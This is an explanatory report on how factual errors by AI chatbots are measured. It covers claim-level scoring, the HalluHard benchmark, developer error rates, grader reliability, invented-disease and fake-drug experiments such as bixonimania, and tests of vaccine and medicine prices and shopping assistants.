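The tester chooses K, and no single value suits every reader, because one who wants a single price needs only one correct claim and one who wants a briefing may need fifty.

LongFact no longer distinguishes well between the best models. Fan and colleagues note that hallucination rates on it fell to around 1% with OpenAI's GPT-5 family, even without web browsing, partly because its topics are thoroughly documented online.

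### A false price among five claims

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the August 2026 US private-sector price of Shingrix, and it answers: "Shingrix is a vaccine against shingles. GSK makes it. Adults take it in two doses. The CDC recommends the second dose two to six months after the first. The private-sector price in August 2026 was $185 per dose."

The first four claims are true and the price is false, since the CDC listed $242.667. The claim-level error rate is therefore 20%, but the person asked about the price and got a wrong answer. The error rate would be the same if the person had asked when to get the second dose, even though the response would have answered that question correctly and the false price would have been an aside.

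The score also depends on how the grader divides the text.

| Way of splitting | True claims | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The first three sentences merged into one claim | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| "At least two months" and "at most six months" counted separately | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| The same, plus "the CDC lists a private-sector price for Shingrix" as a claim | 6 | 1 | 86% |

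The same answer can receive a different score if it is split into claims differently. A fair comparison between models therefore requires the same splitter for all of them. Even then, a model that writes dense sentences may score differently from one that writes plain ones.

Padding has a larger effect. If the chatbot adds 15 true claims about shingles, 19 of its 20 claims are correct and the score rises to 95%. F1@K doesn't prevent this. With K set to 10, the original answer scores 0.53 and the padded one 0.97, although both give the same wrong price. SAFE discards irrelevant claims, but facts about shingles might well count as relevant to a question about a shingles vaccine.

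A tester can avoid the problem by grading the claim that answers the question separately from the other claims and reporting both results. Here, the tester would report that the requested price was wrong and all four other claims were correct.

### HalluHard: longer conversations with citations

Fan and colleagues built the HalluHard test because models were scoring close to the maximum on older tests. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each reply, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

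For the three subjects other than programming, the grader draws five claims at random from each reply. It searches the web in up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, which reads only the extracts on the results page, it opens web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks whether the cited source exists and whether that source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

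One of the paper's examples is a claim that SimpleQA, OpenAI's short-question test, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it says that reference answers should not change over time. Checking only that the cited paper exists would have missed this error.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
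| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These rates are from early 2026, and newer models may do better. The averages also mix two measures. For the first three subjects, the rate is the share of claims that failed, while for programming it is the share of replies with at least one invented package, import or function. Without programming, Claude Opus 4.5 with search averages 30.6% and GPT-5.2 Thinking with search averages 45.7%, which widens the gap between them from 8 points to 15.

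Search helped most with finding real sources. On research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with content that the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, the unsupported share fell less, from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often could not open the PDFs they found, and so cited papers whose details they had not read.

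In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose during a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later, probably because the model treats its own earlier text as reliable. In programming, the rate fell as the follow-up questions became narrower.

More reasoning had no consistent effect on hallucination. In the legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned more also cited more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

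A HalluHard rate differs from the share of claims that are false, because a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination and the grader leaves out claims with no citation. The test is also unsuitable for checking a single important fact, because it samples only five claims per reply. If a reply has 30 claims and only the price is wrong, the sample has a one-in-six chance of including the price.

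### Error rates that developers publish

Developers' own figures are far lower. According to the news site AIgazine, an OpenAI system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) lists the share of incorrect claims as 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI used prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and graded the answers with a model that had web access.

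So the same model has an error rate of 0.8% in one test, and a hallucination rate of 53.8% without search and 38.2% with it in another. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions and from what counts as an error. People ask ChatGPT many easy questions, while Fan and colleagues chose specialised topics and counted true claims as errors if their citations were bad.

Even a low rate per claim can add up. AIgazine gives the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses with at least one major error as 5.8%, about seven times the claim-level rate. If each of n claims has the same chance p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

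1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 8% for an answer with 10 claims and 21% for one with 30. The actual chances may be lower because errors tend to cluster, since one misunderstanding can make several claims wrong.

Other announcements give only relative improvements. According to The Verge (2026), OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its GPT-5.3 predecessor on demanding prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. A 52.5% reduction could be from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, so a patient can't tell from it how often the model still hallucinates.

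For later models, OpenAI's system cards report error rates per response instead of per claim, so the results can't extend the series from 1.1% to 0.8%. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It recorded whether each new reply contained any error and whether it repeated the reported one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures and reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use.

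OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from around the launch on 3 September 2026. The rates changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours and were back at the original values by the next day. Astra's rate was 66% lower than its predecessor's on the first pair of figures and 79% lower on the second.

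OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. But a few points is as large as the whole rate here. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card gives almost no detail about this benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that, outsiders can't calculate a margin of error, and it's unclear what the 4.2% is a share of.

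### How far to trust a model grader

Testers use model graders because people are slow. The annotators in the textbook study spent about two minutes on each judgement. For HalluHard, two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. Fan and colleagues then compared the students' agreed labels with those from three automatic graders.

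| Comparison | Agreement on whether the reference is sound | Agreement on whether the source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's grader agreed with people on content more often than the other two did. But each figure is based on about 120 claims and has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

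A grader can also reach high agreement without telling good claims from bad ones. On research questions, 83.9% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed the content check when it had no search. If the claims in the students' sample failed about as often, a grader that rejected every claim without reading it would agree with the students about 84% of the time. A useful report would give both the share of bad claims the grader catches and the share of good claims it wrongly rejects.

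Human labels aren't always more accurate than automated ones. When Jerry Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers on about 16,000 facts, the two agreed 72% of the time. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. Crowd workers are not specialists, so this doesn't show that SAFE would be more accurate than a doctor or a pharmacist.

Cherif tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models. Three of the methods, including a language model acting as judge, tended to give *correct* answers the higher hallucination scores. A developer who used one of those three without checking it against human labels would have filtered out good answers. The result may not carry over to the large models that now serve as graders, but it is a reason to check a grader for each new use.

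Grader mistakes matter most when errors are rare. Let r be the true error rate, s the share of false claims the grader catches, and f the share of true claims it wrongly flags. Then

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

If half of all claims are false, a grader that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 3% of true ones will measure a false-claim rate of 46.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If 1% are false, it will measure 3.9%, and about three quarters of its flags will be mistakes. It would also understate improvement, since halving the true rate from 2% to 1% would lower the measured rate only from 4.7% to 3.9%.

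OpenAI's 0.8% figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking therefore implies that its grader wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.8% of true claims. It doesn't show how many false claims the grader missed. If the grader caught only half of the false claims and never flagged a true one, the true rate would be 1.6%. In a separate part of the GPT-5.6 system card, on forecasting misbehaviour in ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledges its grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, meaning many of its flags are false alarms.

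### Claims that no source settles, and sources that are wrong

A search can't settle some claims, such as the invented $75 refund on Shingrix. Suppose a grader checks 100 claims and finds 80 supported, 5 contradicted and 15 unsettled. The error rate is 20% if unsettled claims count as errors, 5% if they count as correct, and 5.9% if the tester leaves them out. All three rules are defensible, but they measure different things, so comparing two tests means little if they use different rules.

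Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE's reliance on short extracts makes the problem worse. The evidence may be in a table or footnote that the extract leaves out, so a true claim looks unsupported. An ambiguous extract can also seem to confirm a false claim. Prices usually appear in tables, so a grader that opens the full page will probably check them more accurately.

The page a grader checks against can also be wrong or out of date. A grader that finds the website MedicalCostInfo, which gives a range of $150 to $250 per dose, could accept the false price of $185. A grader that finds the CDC's March 2026 list, which gives $215.508, could reject the correct August price of $242.67.

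Fan and colleagues used medical guidelines that were public before 2023, so that the models would probably have seen them in training. But guidelines change, so a claim can match its source and still be out-of-date advice. For prices, the tester can reduce this problem by naming the official list and its date in the grader's instructions.

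## Experiments that plant a false detail

A test that grades answers against a price list or a medical guideline will mark some of them incorrectly if that source is out of date. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a disease, a laboratory test or a medicine, mentioning it as if it were real, and checking whether the reply casts doubt on it or elaborates on it. A reply that explains the causes of an invented disease is wrong, regardless of what a web search finds.

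These are false-premise questions, which take something untrue for granted. Another is "Why did the price of Shingrix fall in July 2026?", when CDC's listed prices had risen. A model may accept such a premise despite having the information to reject it. *When helpfulness backfires*, which used 550 common drugs with matching brand and generic names, found that models did not reliably resist illogical requests even when they had the knowledge to spot the flaw. Invented names test a different ability. No training text describes an invented disease, so the model has only the unfamiliar name to go on, and rare but real diseases have unfamiliar names too.

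### Made-up terms in patient cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the best-known experiment of this kind in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. They tested language models on 300 patient cases designed by doctors, each with one made-up disease, symptom or test. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they gave the models the cases first without guidance and then with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

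*AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (Medical Economics, 2025) reports that, without the caution, six models hallucinated in 66% of cases on average. The worst, a distilled version of DeepSeek (a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs), did so in more than 80%. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the best, at 53%. The article also gives 50% as the bottom of the range, but that figure probably comes from a different condition.

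The caution lowered the average to 44% and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. The average fell by a third and GPT-4o's rate by more than half, though Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, described the result as cutting the errors nearly in half. With 300 cases, each model's rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance can't explain a fall as large as GPT-4o's. Lowering the temperature made no real difference, which is unsurprising if the most probable reply already accepts the made-up term.

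Omar and colleagues counted a reply as a hallucination if it endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A reply passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible error or left the detail out. A model could therefore pass by leaving out a made-up test that it had not identified as false, and the doctor reading the reply would get no warning. Every case contained a made-up term, so the results don't show whether the caution would also make a model cast doubt on rare but genuine tests.

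Developers have since replaced these models, but newer ones don't always do better. According to Respan, an AI software vendor, a 2026 follow-up in *npj Digital Medicine* measured 65% for GPT-5 under the same procedure, against 53% for GPT-4o. If both models saw all 300 cases, the 12-point gap is too large to be chance. GPT-6 Astra abstains more often than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, so it may also flag made-up terms more often, but this is a guess based on a different kind of test.

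In another experiment, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested a false premise by asking Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini medical questions about images they hadn't provided. Sapio (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* that the models made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases, using assumptions based on the patient's demographic group. This is much lower than GPT-5's 65%, perhaps because a missing image is easier to notice than a fake syndrome.

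The Mount Sinai group's follow-up, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, examined how the wording and setting of a false claim affect whether models accept it. According to heise online's *Medical False Statements*, models accepted about 8.9% of false claims in text from the discussion site Reddit, but accepted more of those in clinical notes. They also accepted more claims when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed them. The Reddit text and the clinical notes did not always contain the same claims, so the claims themselves may explain part of the difference between the two. Still, a rate measured on patient cases probably shouldn't be applied to questions about something a user read on social media.

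### Made-up medicines

Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Drug or Pokémon?*, examined whether language models can tell fabricated medications from real ones. *What's in a Name?* (2026) looked more closely at what models write about drugs that don't exist. One of its prompts is a multiple-choice question about what a made-up drug is. One of the four options fits the drug's name, since parts of drug names often indicate the type of drug, and another is "non-existent drug". This should be easier than Omar and colleagues' test, because the prompt raises the possibility that the drug is fake.

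The researchers also took 70 responses that treated a made-up drug as real and checked every claim in them against information about real drugs.

| What the response contained | Share of the 70 responses |
|---|---|
| Only claims that matched real drugs | 31% |
| A mixture of matching and made-up claims | 47% |
| Only made-up claims | 21% |

So nearly four in five responses contained real information about a different drug. Often the model had treated the made-up name as another name for a real product and given it that product's properties. This resembles quoting Gardasil's price for Shingrix, except that the product in the question doesn't exist. A checker who looked up each claim without the drug's name might pass many of them. The sample included only responses that had accepted the made-up drug as real, so the percentages don't show how often models do that.

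### Bixonimania, a disease planted on the web

In all these tests, the prompt contained the false detail. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, put one on the public web instead. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March 2024 | A post on the blogging site Medium uses the name |
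| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint (a paper that has not been through peer review) appears on Preprints.org |
| April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe the disease as real |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the journal *Cureus* mentions the disease as real |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
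| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint |

The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), put the disease's frequency at roughly 1 in 90,000 people. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), described a randomised trial. Both listed a lead author whose name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser".

The second preprint contains many other warning signs. It describes the participants as "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding, in recognition of "its work in advanced trickery". Some of the signs take a little specialist knowledge to recognise. The paper gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, the range from green to red, and reports skin types Q to Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI. It also cites two articles on bixonimania from 2023, the year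 before the name appeared online.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, drawing on the report in *Nature*, quotes some of the replies from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some replies answered direct questions about the disease, and others answered questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

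In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that a chatbot given only symptoms would first suggest conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania, the made-up disease, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. A real patient might have stopped asking before then.

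Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how web pages become training data through Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. But the chatbots more likely found the pages through a web search, because the April replies came at most about six weeks after the first blog post, which is very little time to collect new data, train a model and release it. A model asked directly about bixonimania could also have made up an answer without having seen any of the pages, as Omar and colleagues' models did with made-up terms. Asking about a second invented disease that nobody had posted online would help separate these explanations.

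People repeated the claim too. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes. In the discussion section of their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, they call bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". Osmanovic Thunström believes this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, but she gave no before-and-after figures.

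Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), nearly two years after posting it, because its content was fabricated. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the experiment became public. The name is now of little use for new tests, because a chatbot that searches for it will find articles explaining the hoax. The original experiment shows that a few planted texts can be enough to mislead several major chatbots, but it produced only examples of replies, not a hallucination rate.

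### Whether repeating a planted page is a hallucination

A chatbot that finds the preprints and describes bixonimania as a rare eyelid condition is repeating its source accurately, but the claim is false. Whether to call this a hallucination is disputed, as in the case of Google's AI Overview and the nonexistent *Encanto* sequel. Anyone who reserves the term for content without a source would attribute the error to the preprints, while anyone who judges the service as a whole would call the reply a hallucination.

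It is also doubtful that the chatbot was fully faithful. The second preprint repeatedly describes its participants as made up, so a summary that presents the trial as genuine omits something important. This objection is weaker if the search returned only the abstract, which mentions the impossible skin types but doesn't describe the participants as made up.

The same question arises when the false detail is in the prompt. If a case mentions a fictitious syndrome and the model repeats the name in its summary, the summary is faithful to the case. If the model also explains the syndrome's causes and recommends a treatment, nothing in the case supports those additions, and they are hallucinations under either definition. Omar and colleagues' rate combines the two kinds of reply. Separating them would be useful because they may need different remedies. Checks on sources could stop a chatbot from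 repeating a planted page, but they wouldn't stop a model from making up a treatment.

### A discount that does not exist

To apply this design to prices, suppose an uninsured patient in August 2026 asks, "At the US private-sector price, what will two doses of Shingrix cost me after GSK's $75 second-dose refund?" The refund is fictitious, and two doses cost $485.33. The replies below are invented examples.

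| Reply | Result under Omar and colleagues' rule | What the patient learns |
|---|---|---|
| "$410.33. Send GSK your receipt within 90 days." | Hallucination | A wrong total and a made-up deadline |
| "$410.33." | Hallucination | A wrong total |
| "$485.33." | Pass | The right total, but the patient may still expect $75 back |
| "$485.33. I can't find that refund, so please check with GSK." | Pass | The right total and a reason to doubt the refund |
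| "$485.33. GSK has never offered a discount on any vaccine." | Pass | The right total and a sweeping claim that may be false |

The third and fifth replies show why a tester should record more than a pass or a fail. The tester should also mark separately whether a reply casts doubt on the refund and any new claim it adds.

An invented discount is more likely than an invented disease to match a real one, because a company might already offer a $75 refund or introduce one the following month. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the refund a distinctive made-up name and searching for it on the day of the test.

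The test also needs questions about real discounts, such as the $10 that the Idaho health district takes off for paying cash. A model that denied that any discount existed would get a perfect score on the fictitious ones but be useless to a patient entitled to a real one. The tester should report both how often the model accepts false discounts and how often it rejects genuine ones.

The tester can plant a false web page about the refund in a private set of search results. Posting the page publicly could mislead real patients, and the *Cureus* paper shows that a planted claim can spread beyond the experiment.

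### From planted details to ordinary use

Omar and colleagues' rates apply only to questions that contain a made-up detail. The effect on ordinary use also depends on how common such questions are:

share of all answers affected = share of questions with a false detail × share of those details the model accepts

If one question in 1,000 contains a made-up term and the model accepts 66% of them, about 0.07% of all answers are affected. If one question in 20 contains one, the figure is 3.3%. These experiments can't show how often real questions contain made-up terms, because the researchers added the false details themselves. Estimating that would require checking users' assumptions in a sample of real conversations.

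People's real mistakes may also differ from the planted ones. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of tests that alter medical questions, classified Omar and colleagues' experiment as unlike real-world use because of "intentional misrepresentation". Medical Economics mentions more innocent sources of false details in prompts, such as a typing error, a misheard symptom or a mistake copied from an earlier record. But such errors usually misspell or misplace a real term, and a model that works out what the user meant may be helping. Someone asking about Shingrix is probably more likely to remember an old price or confuse two discounts than to name a refund that never existed.

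The artificial design matters less for judging whether someone could mislead chatbots on purpose. Osmanovic Thunström's team posted only two blog entries and two preprints, all full of jokes, and she had not expected the preprints to be accepted. Someone posting false material to sell a product would leave out the jokes, making it harder to recognize as fake.

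## Tests on vaccines, medicine prices and products

No published test seems to compare chatbots' answers to open questions about vaccine prices with a dated price list. The closest tests cover general facts about vaccines, the forms and prices of other medicines, and the products that shopping assistants recommend. In some of these tests the model answers from memory, and in others it reads web pages first. The errors differ between the two kinds of test, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

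### Multiple-choice questions about vaccines

*Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* introduced VaxEval, a test of 1,886 multiple-choice questions on 14 vaccines. The researchers tested seven models in October 2024 and six newer ones in July 2025, so the results are for models that are more than a year old. They tried three types of prompt.

| Prompt | English | Spanish | Chinese |
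|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 85.0% | 90.3% | 79.9% |
| The question after some solved examples | 86.9% | 90.2% | 81.8% |
| The question with an instruction to reason step by step | 86.1% | 70.6% | 78.2% |
| Average | 86.0% | 83.7% | 80.0% |

English had the highest average, but the differences may not be due to language alone. Spanish scores were higher than English scores with two of the three prompts, and the Chinese average would be about 83% without Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 45.5%. The questions also differed between languages. When the researchers translated the same 100 questions into all three languages, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well in each.

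On "cost and accessibility", the models' average accuracy was 82.6%, ranging from 71.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The category has only 67 questions (3.55% of the test), so each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 11 points. The gap between the best and worst models is too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller gaps could be.

These scores are weak evidence about prices. The researchers describe the category as questions about access to vaccination, for example through national immunisation programmes. The format is a bigger problem, because a model that must choose one of four options can't invent a figure. Suppose a question about Shingrix's US private-sector price in August 2026 offered $135.41, $185, $242.67 and $329.09. A model with no information about the price would have a one-in-four chance of being right. A model that had learned only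 the March price of $215.51 might choose the nearest option, $242.67, which is correct. Without the options, the first model would almost certainly be wrong and the second would give an outdated price.

Guessing also raises the score. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest,

accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

An accuracy of 82.6% then corresponds to knowing about 77% of the answers. The researchers treat multiple-choice accuracy as an upper limit on factual recall and recommend open-ended tests next.

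They also examined 150 wrong answers, 50 from each of the three most accurate models. About half (74) were overgeneralisations, in which the model chose a broad statement and ignored a condition specific to the vaccine. Another 19 had the wrong interval between doses, 15 missed a reason not to vaccinate and 14 applied the wrong age limit. In one case, a model recommended two doses where people aged 15 and over need three. The multiple-choice format may inflate the share of overgeneralisations, because one option is often a broad statement.

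The published counts add up to 146 and omit one of the eight categories, policies that changed over time. The other four errors may belong in that category. A test on vaccine prices would probably find a larger share of outdated answers, because manufacturers can change their prices every year. The closest equivalent of an overgeneralisation would be giving a single price for Shingrix regardless of who is buying.

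### Products that do not exist, listed from memory

Open-ended questions let a model invent answers. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without web search, to list every formulation of 290 medicines available in the United States, such as a 200 mg tablet or a 2% cream. They ran the test in the summer of 2025 and compared the lists with LexiDrug, a reference database for pharmacists.

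GPT-4o listed 2,057 formulations, of which 330 (16%) did not exist. The average was 1.14 false entries per medicine, but the median was 0 and at least three quarters of the medicines had no more than one. A minority of medicines with many false entries raised the average. GPT-4o also left out 358 of the 2,088 real formulations.

The study's overall accuracy figure of 65.6% seems too low. It implies 1,369 correct formulations, which is the number left after subtracting both the 330 false entries and the 358 missing ones from GPT-4o's list. The missing formulations were never on that list, so only the false entries should be subtracted. That leaves 1,727, which means about 84% of the formulations GPT-4o listed were real.

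The prompt may have encouraged GPT-4o to invent formulations, because it limited the output to formulations and left no way to express doubt. The result is still relevant to prices, because price lists give a price for a particular form and package. A chatbot that invents a package also has to invent its price or use the price of a real product.

Newer models still make errors of this kind when they rely on memory. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on transcribing prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics. The models also had to supply each medicine's generic name, which is never printed on the prescriptions. Most of the fabrications about medicines were in these generic names. The models more often gave a false active ingredient for a real medicine they had read on the page than invented a whole medicine.

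### A study of medicine prices in six countries

Dranias, Mujtaba and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus directly for the prices of three expensive drugs in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Germany and Japan. The prices were for modelling a "most-favoured-nation" policy, which ties what Americans pay for a drug to lower prices abroad. They presented the study, *EVALUATING AI MODELS FOR DRUG PRICING ANALYTICS*, at a health economics conference in May 2026.

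The researchers used three prompts for each drug and country. The first was deliberately ambiguous, the second required the answer in a fixed structure, and the third added the policy background to that structure. Running the prompts on two models produced 108 outputs. Each output received a score from 0 to 3 based on the price, the unit and whether the citation was traceable. Prices collected by people served as the reference.

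| Measure | Gain from structured prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 58% | 0.014 |
| Currency unit accuracy | 28.5% | 0.0002 |
| Overall quality score | 37.5% | 0.002 |

These are improvements in scores, so they don't show how often the models gave a wrong price. The average score with structured prompts was about 2.11 out of 3, which implies about 1.5 with the ambiguous prompt. If the price, unit and citation are worth one point each, an answer with a wrong price can still score 2. Dranias and colleagues report no separate gain for the price, which matters most to a buyer.

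Part of the gain may also come from differences in scoring. A computer program checked the structured answers, while two reviewers scored the ambiguous ones and agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.64). Structure still plausibly helps, because a form with fields for the country, currency, package and source requires specific answers.

GPT-5's citation scores were 50% higher than Claude 4 Opus's, but this is weak evidence for preferring GPT-5, because the p-value was 0.05 and the test covered only three drugs. Three of the four researchers work for the company AureusIQ, and they conclude that healthcare has a growing need for "robust model evaluation services".

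### Prices from shopping assistants

Shopping assistants search the web, so they could copy a current price instead of recalling one. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025) tested whether they do. Mercor, a company that also sells expert-written training data, gave ten models web search and 400 tasks, including 100 on shopping. In a published example that is not one of the 400, a man in Halifax, Canada, asks the model to suggest two laptops that can run a particular game and cost no more than 800 Canadian dollars each.

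For each requirement that depends on web sources, a grader first checks whether the reply claims to meet it. If not, the reply scores 0. Otherwise, the grader checks the claim against the pages the model retrieved or linked to, and gives +1 if they support it and −1 if they don't. A reply that recommends several products scores −1 if even one price is unsupported.

The scores for prices ranged from −28 for Gemini 3 Pro to +23 for GPT-5.1. A score of −28 means roughly that unsupported price claims outnumbered supported ones by 28 per 100 requirements. It could result from 64 unsupported and 36 supported claims, or from 40 unsupported claims, 12 supported claims and 48 requirements that scored zero, so it can't be converted into an error rate. *Introducing the AI Consumer Index* (Foody, 2025) lists giving the price among the tasks with negative average scores. Four of the ten models had negative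 average scores on this task.

The share of shopping and gaming claims needing a source that passed the check ranged from 38.0% for Gemini 3 Pro to 70.8% for GPT-5.1. Even with web search switched on, the best model failed on about 29% of these claims.

An unsupported price may have been correct. The shop may have changed the price before the grader opened the page, or the program that extracts text from web pages may have missed it. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest score for shopping links, −54, so in some cases the grader may have had no working page to check. The researchers noticed a few errors in these checks but did not give an error rate.

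These results are from November 2025, and newer models are probably better at finding pages. According to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.7% on BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure information online. But BrowseComp doesn't test prices, and a model can find the right page and still misreport what is on it.

ShoppingComp tests an earlier step, finding suitable products. Tou, Zeng and colleagues at ByteDance built it from 145 tasks with long lists of requirements (*SHOPPING COMP*, 2025). They compared each model's recommendations with a list of products that people had verified. Without search tools, every model found only 1% to 3% of the listed products. With search tools, GPT-5.2 found 26%.

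GPT-5.2's main score on ShoppingComp was 17.8%, compared with 30.0% for human experts. This score combines the share of listed products found with the share of recommendations that were on the list. The test is so strict that more than 60% of the products the experts chose were not on the lists, so a low score doesn't mean that a model invented products. ShoppingComp has no separate score for prices.

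Reading more pages did not make the explanations more reliable. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which collect many sources before writing a report, both scored above 22% at finding products. But smaller shares of the reasons they gave for their choices were valid, at 83% and 88%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.2.

### Which errors remain when a model can look up the price

Live retrieval should help most with a price that the model never learned or that changed after training. This is partly an inference, because none of these studies tested the same model on the same price questions with and without search. The closest comparison in medicine is a second experiment by Henry and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o 83 lists of medicines and asked whether any two interacted. On average, it answered 54.7% correctly from memory and 69.2% with one web search.

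However, for lists of medicines that don't interact, the median share of correct answers fell from 100% to 40% with search. Perhaps a search for several medicines tends to return pages about interactions even when those medicines have none. The two conditions also used different versions of GPT-4o, so search may not be the only cause. A price question could go wrong in a similar way if a user asked about a discount that doesn't exist and the search returned pages about other discounts.

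Checking a reliable database would prevent some errors. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart medicine isosorbide mononitrate, in three cases. It mistook the tablets for a blood thinner in one, a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in the third. The researchers suggest automatic look-ups in official medicine databases, but factual errors made up only 14% of the system's failures, and most of the rest would have remained even with perfect look-ups.

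Retrieval also doesn't guarantee a current answer. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. AI Overviews made this error even though it summarises search results. The chatbots also tended to give information for the United States unless the user mentioned being in the UK. Someone in France or Germany who asks about Shingrix could therefore get a correct American price that doesn't apply to them.

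Chatbots can also confuse similar products. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, found that ChatGPT recommended a 2026 Cadillac XT6, although the XT6 was discontinued in the United States in 2025. It also recommended a hybrid "Lexus TX350h", although only the TX550 comes as a hybrid. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all mixed up model years in their comparison charts. In each case the chatbot started from a real product and got a detail wrong, as it would if it took the price of Shingrix from the wrong year's list or the wrong row.

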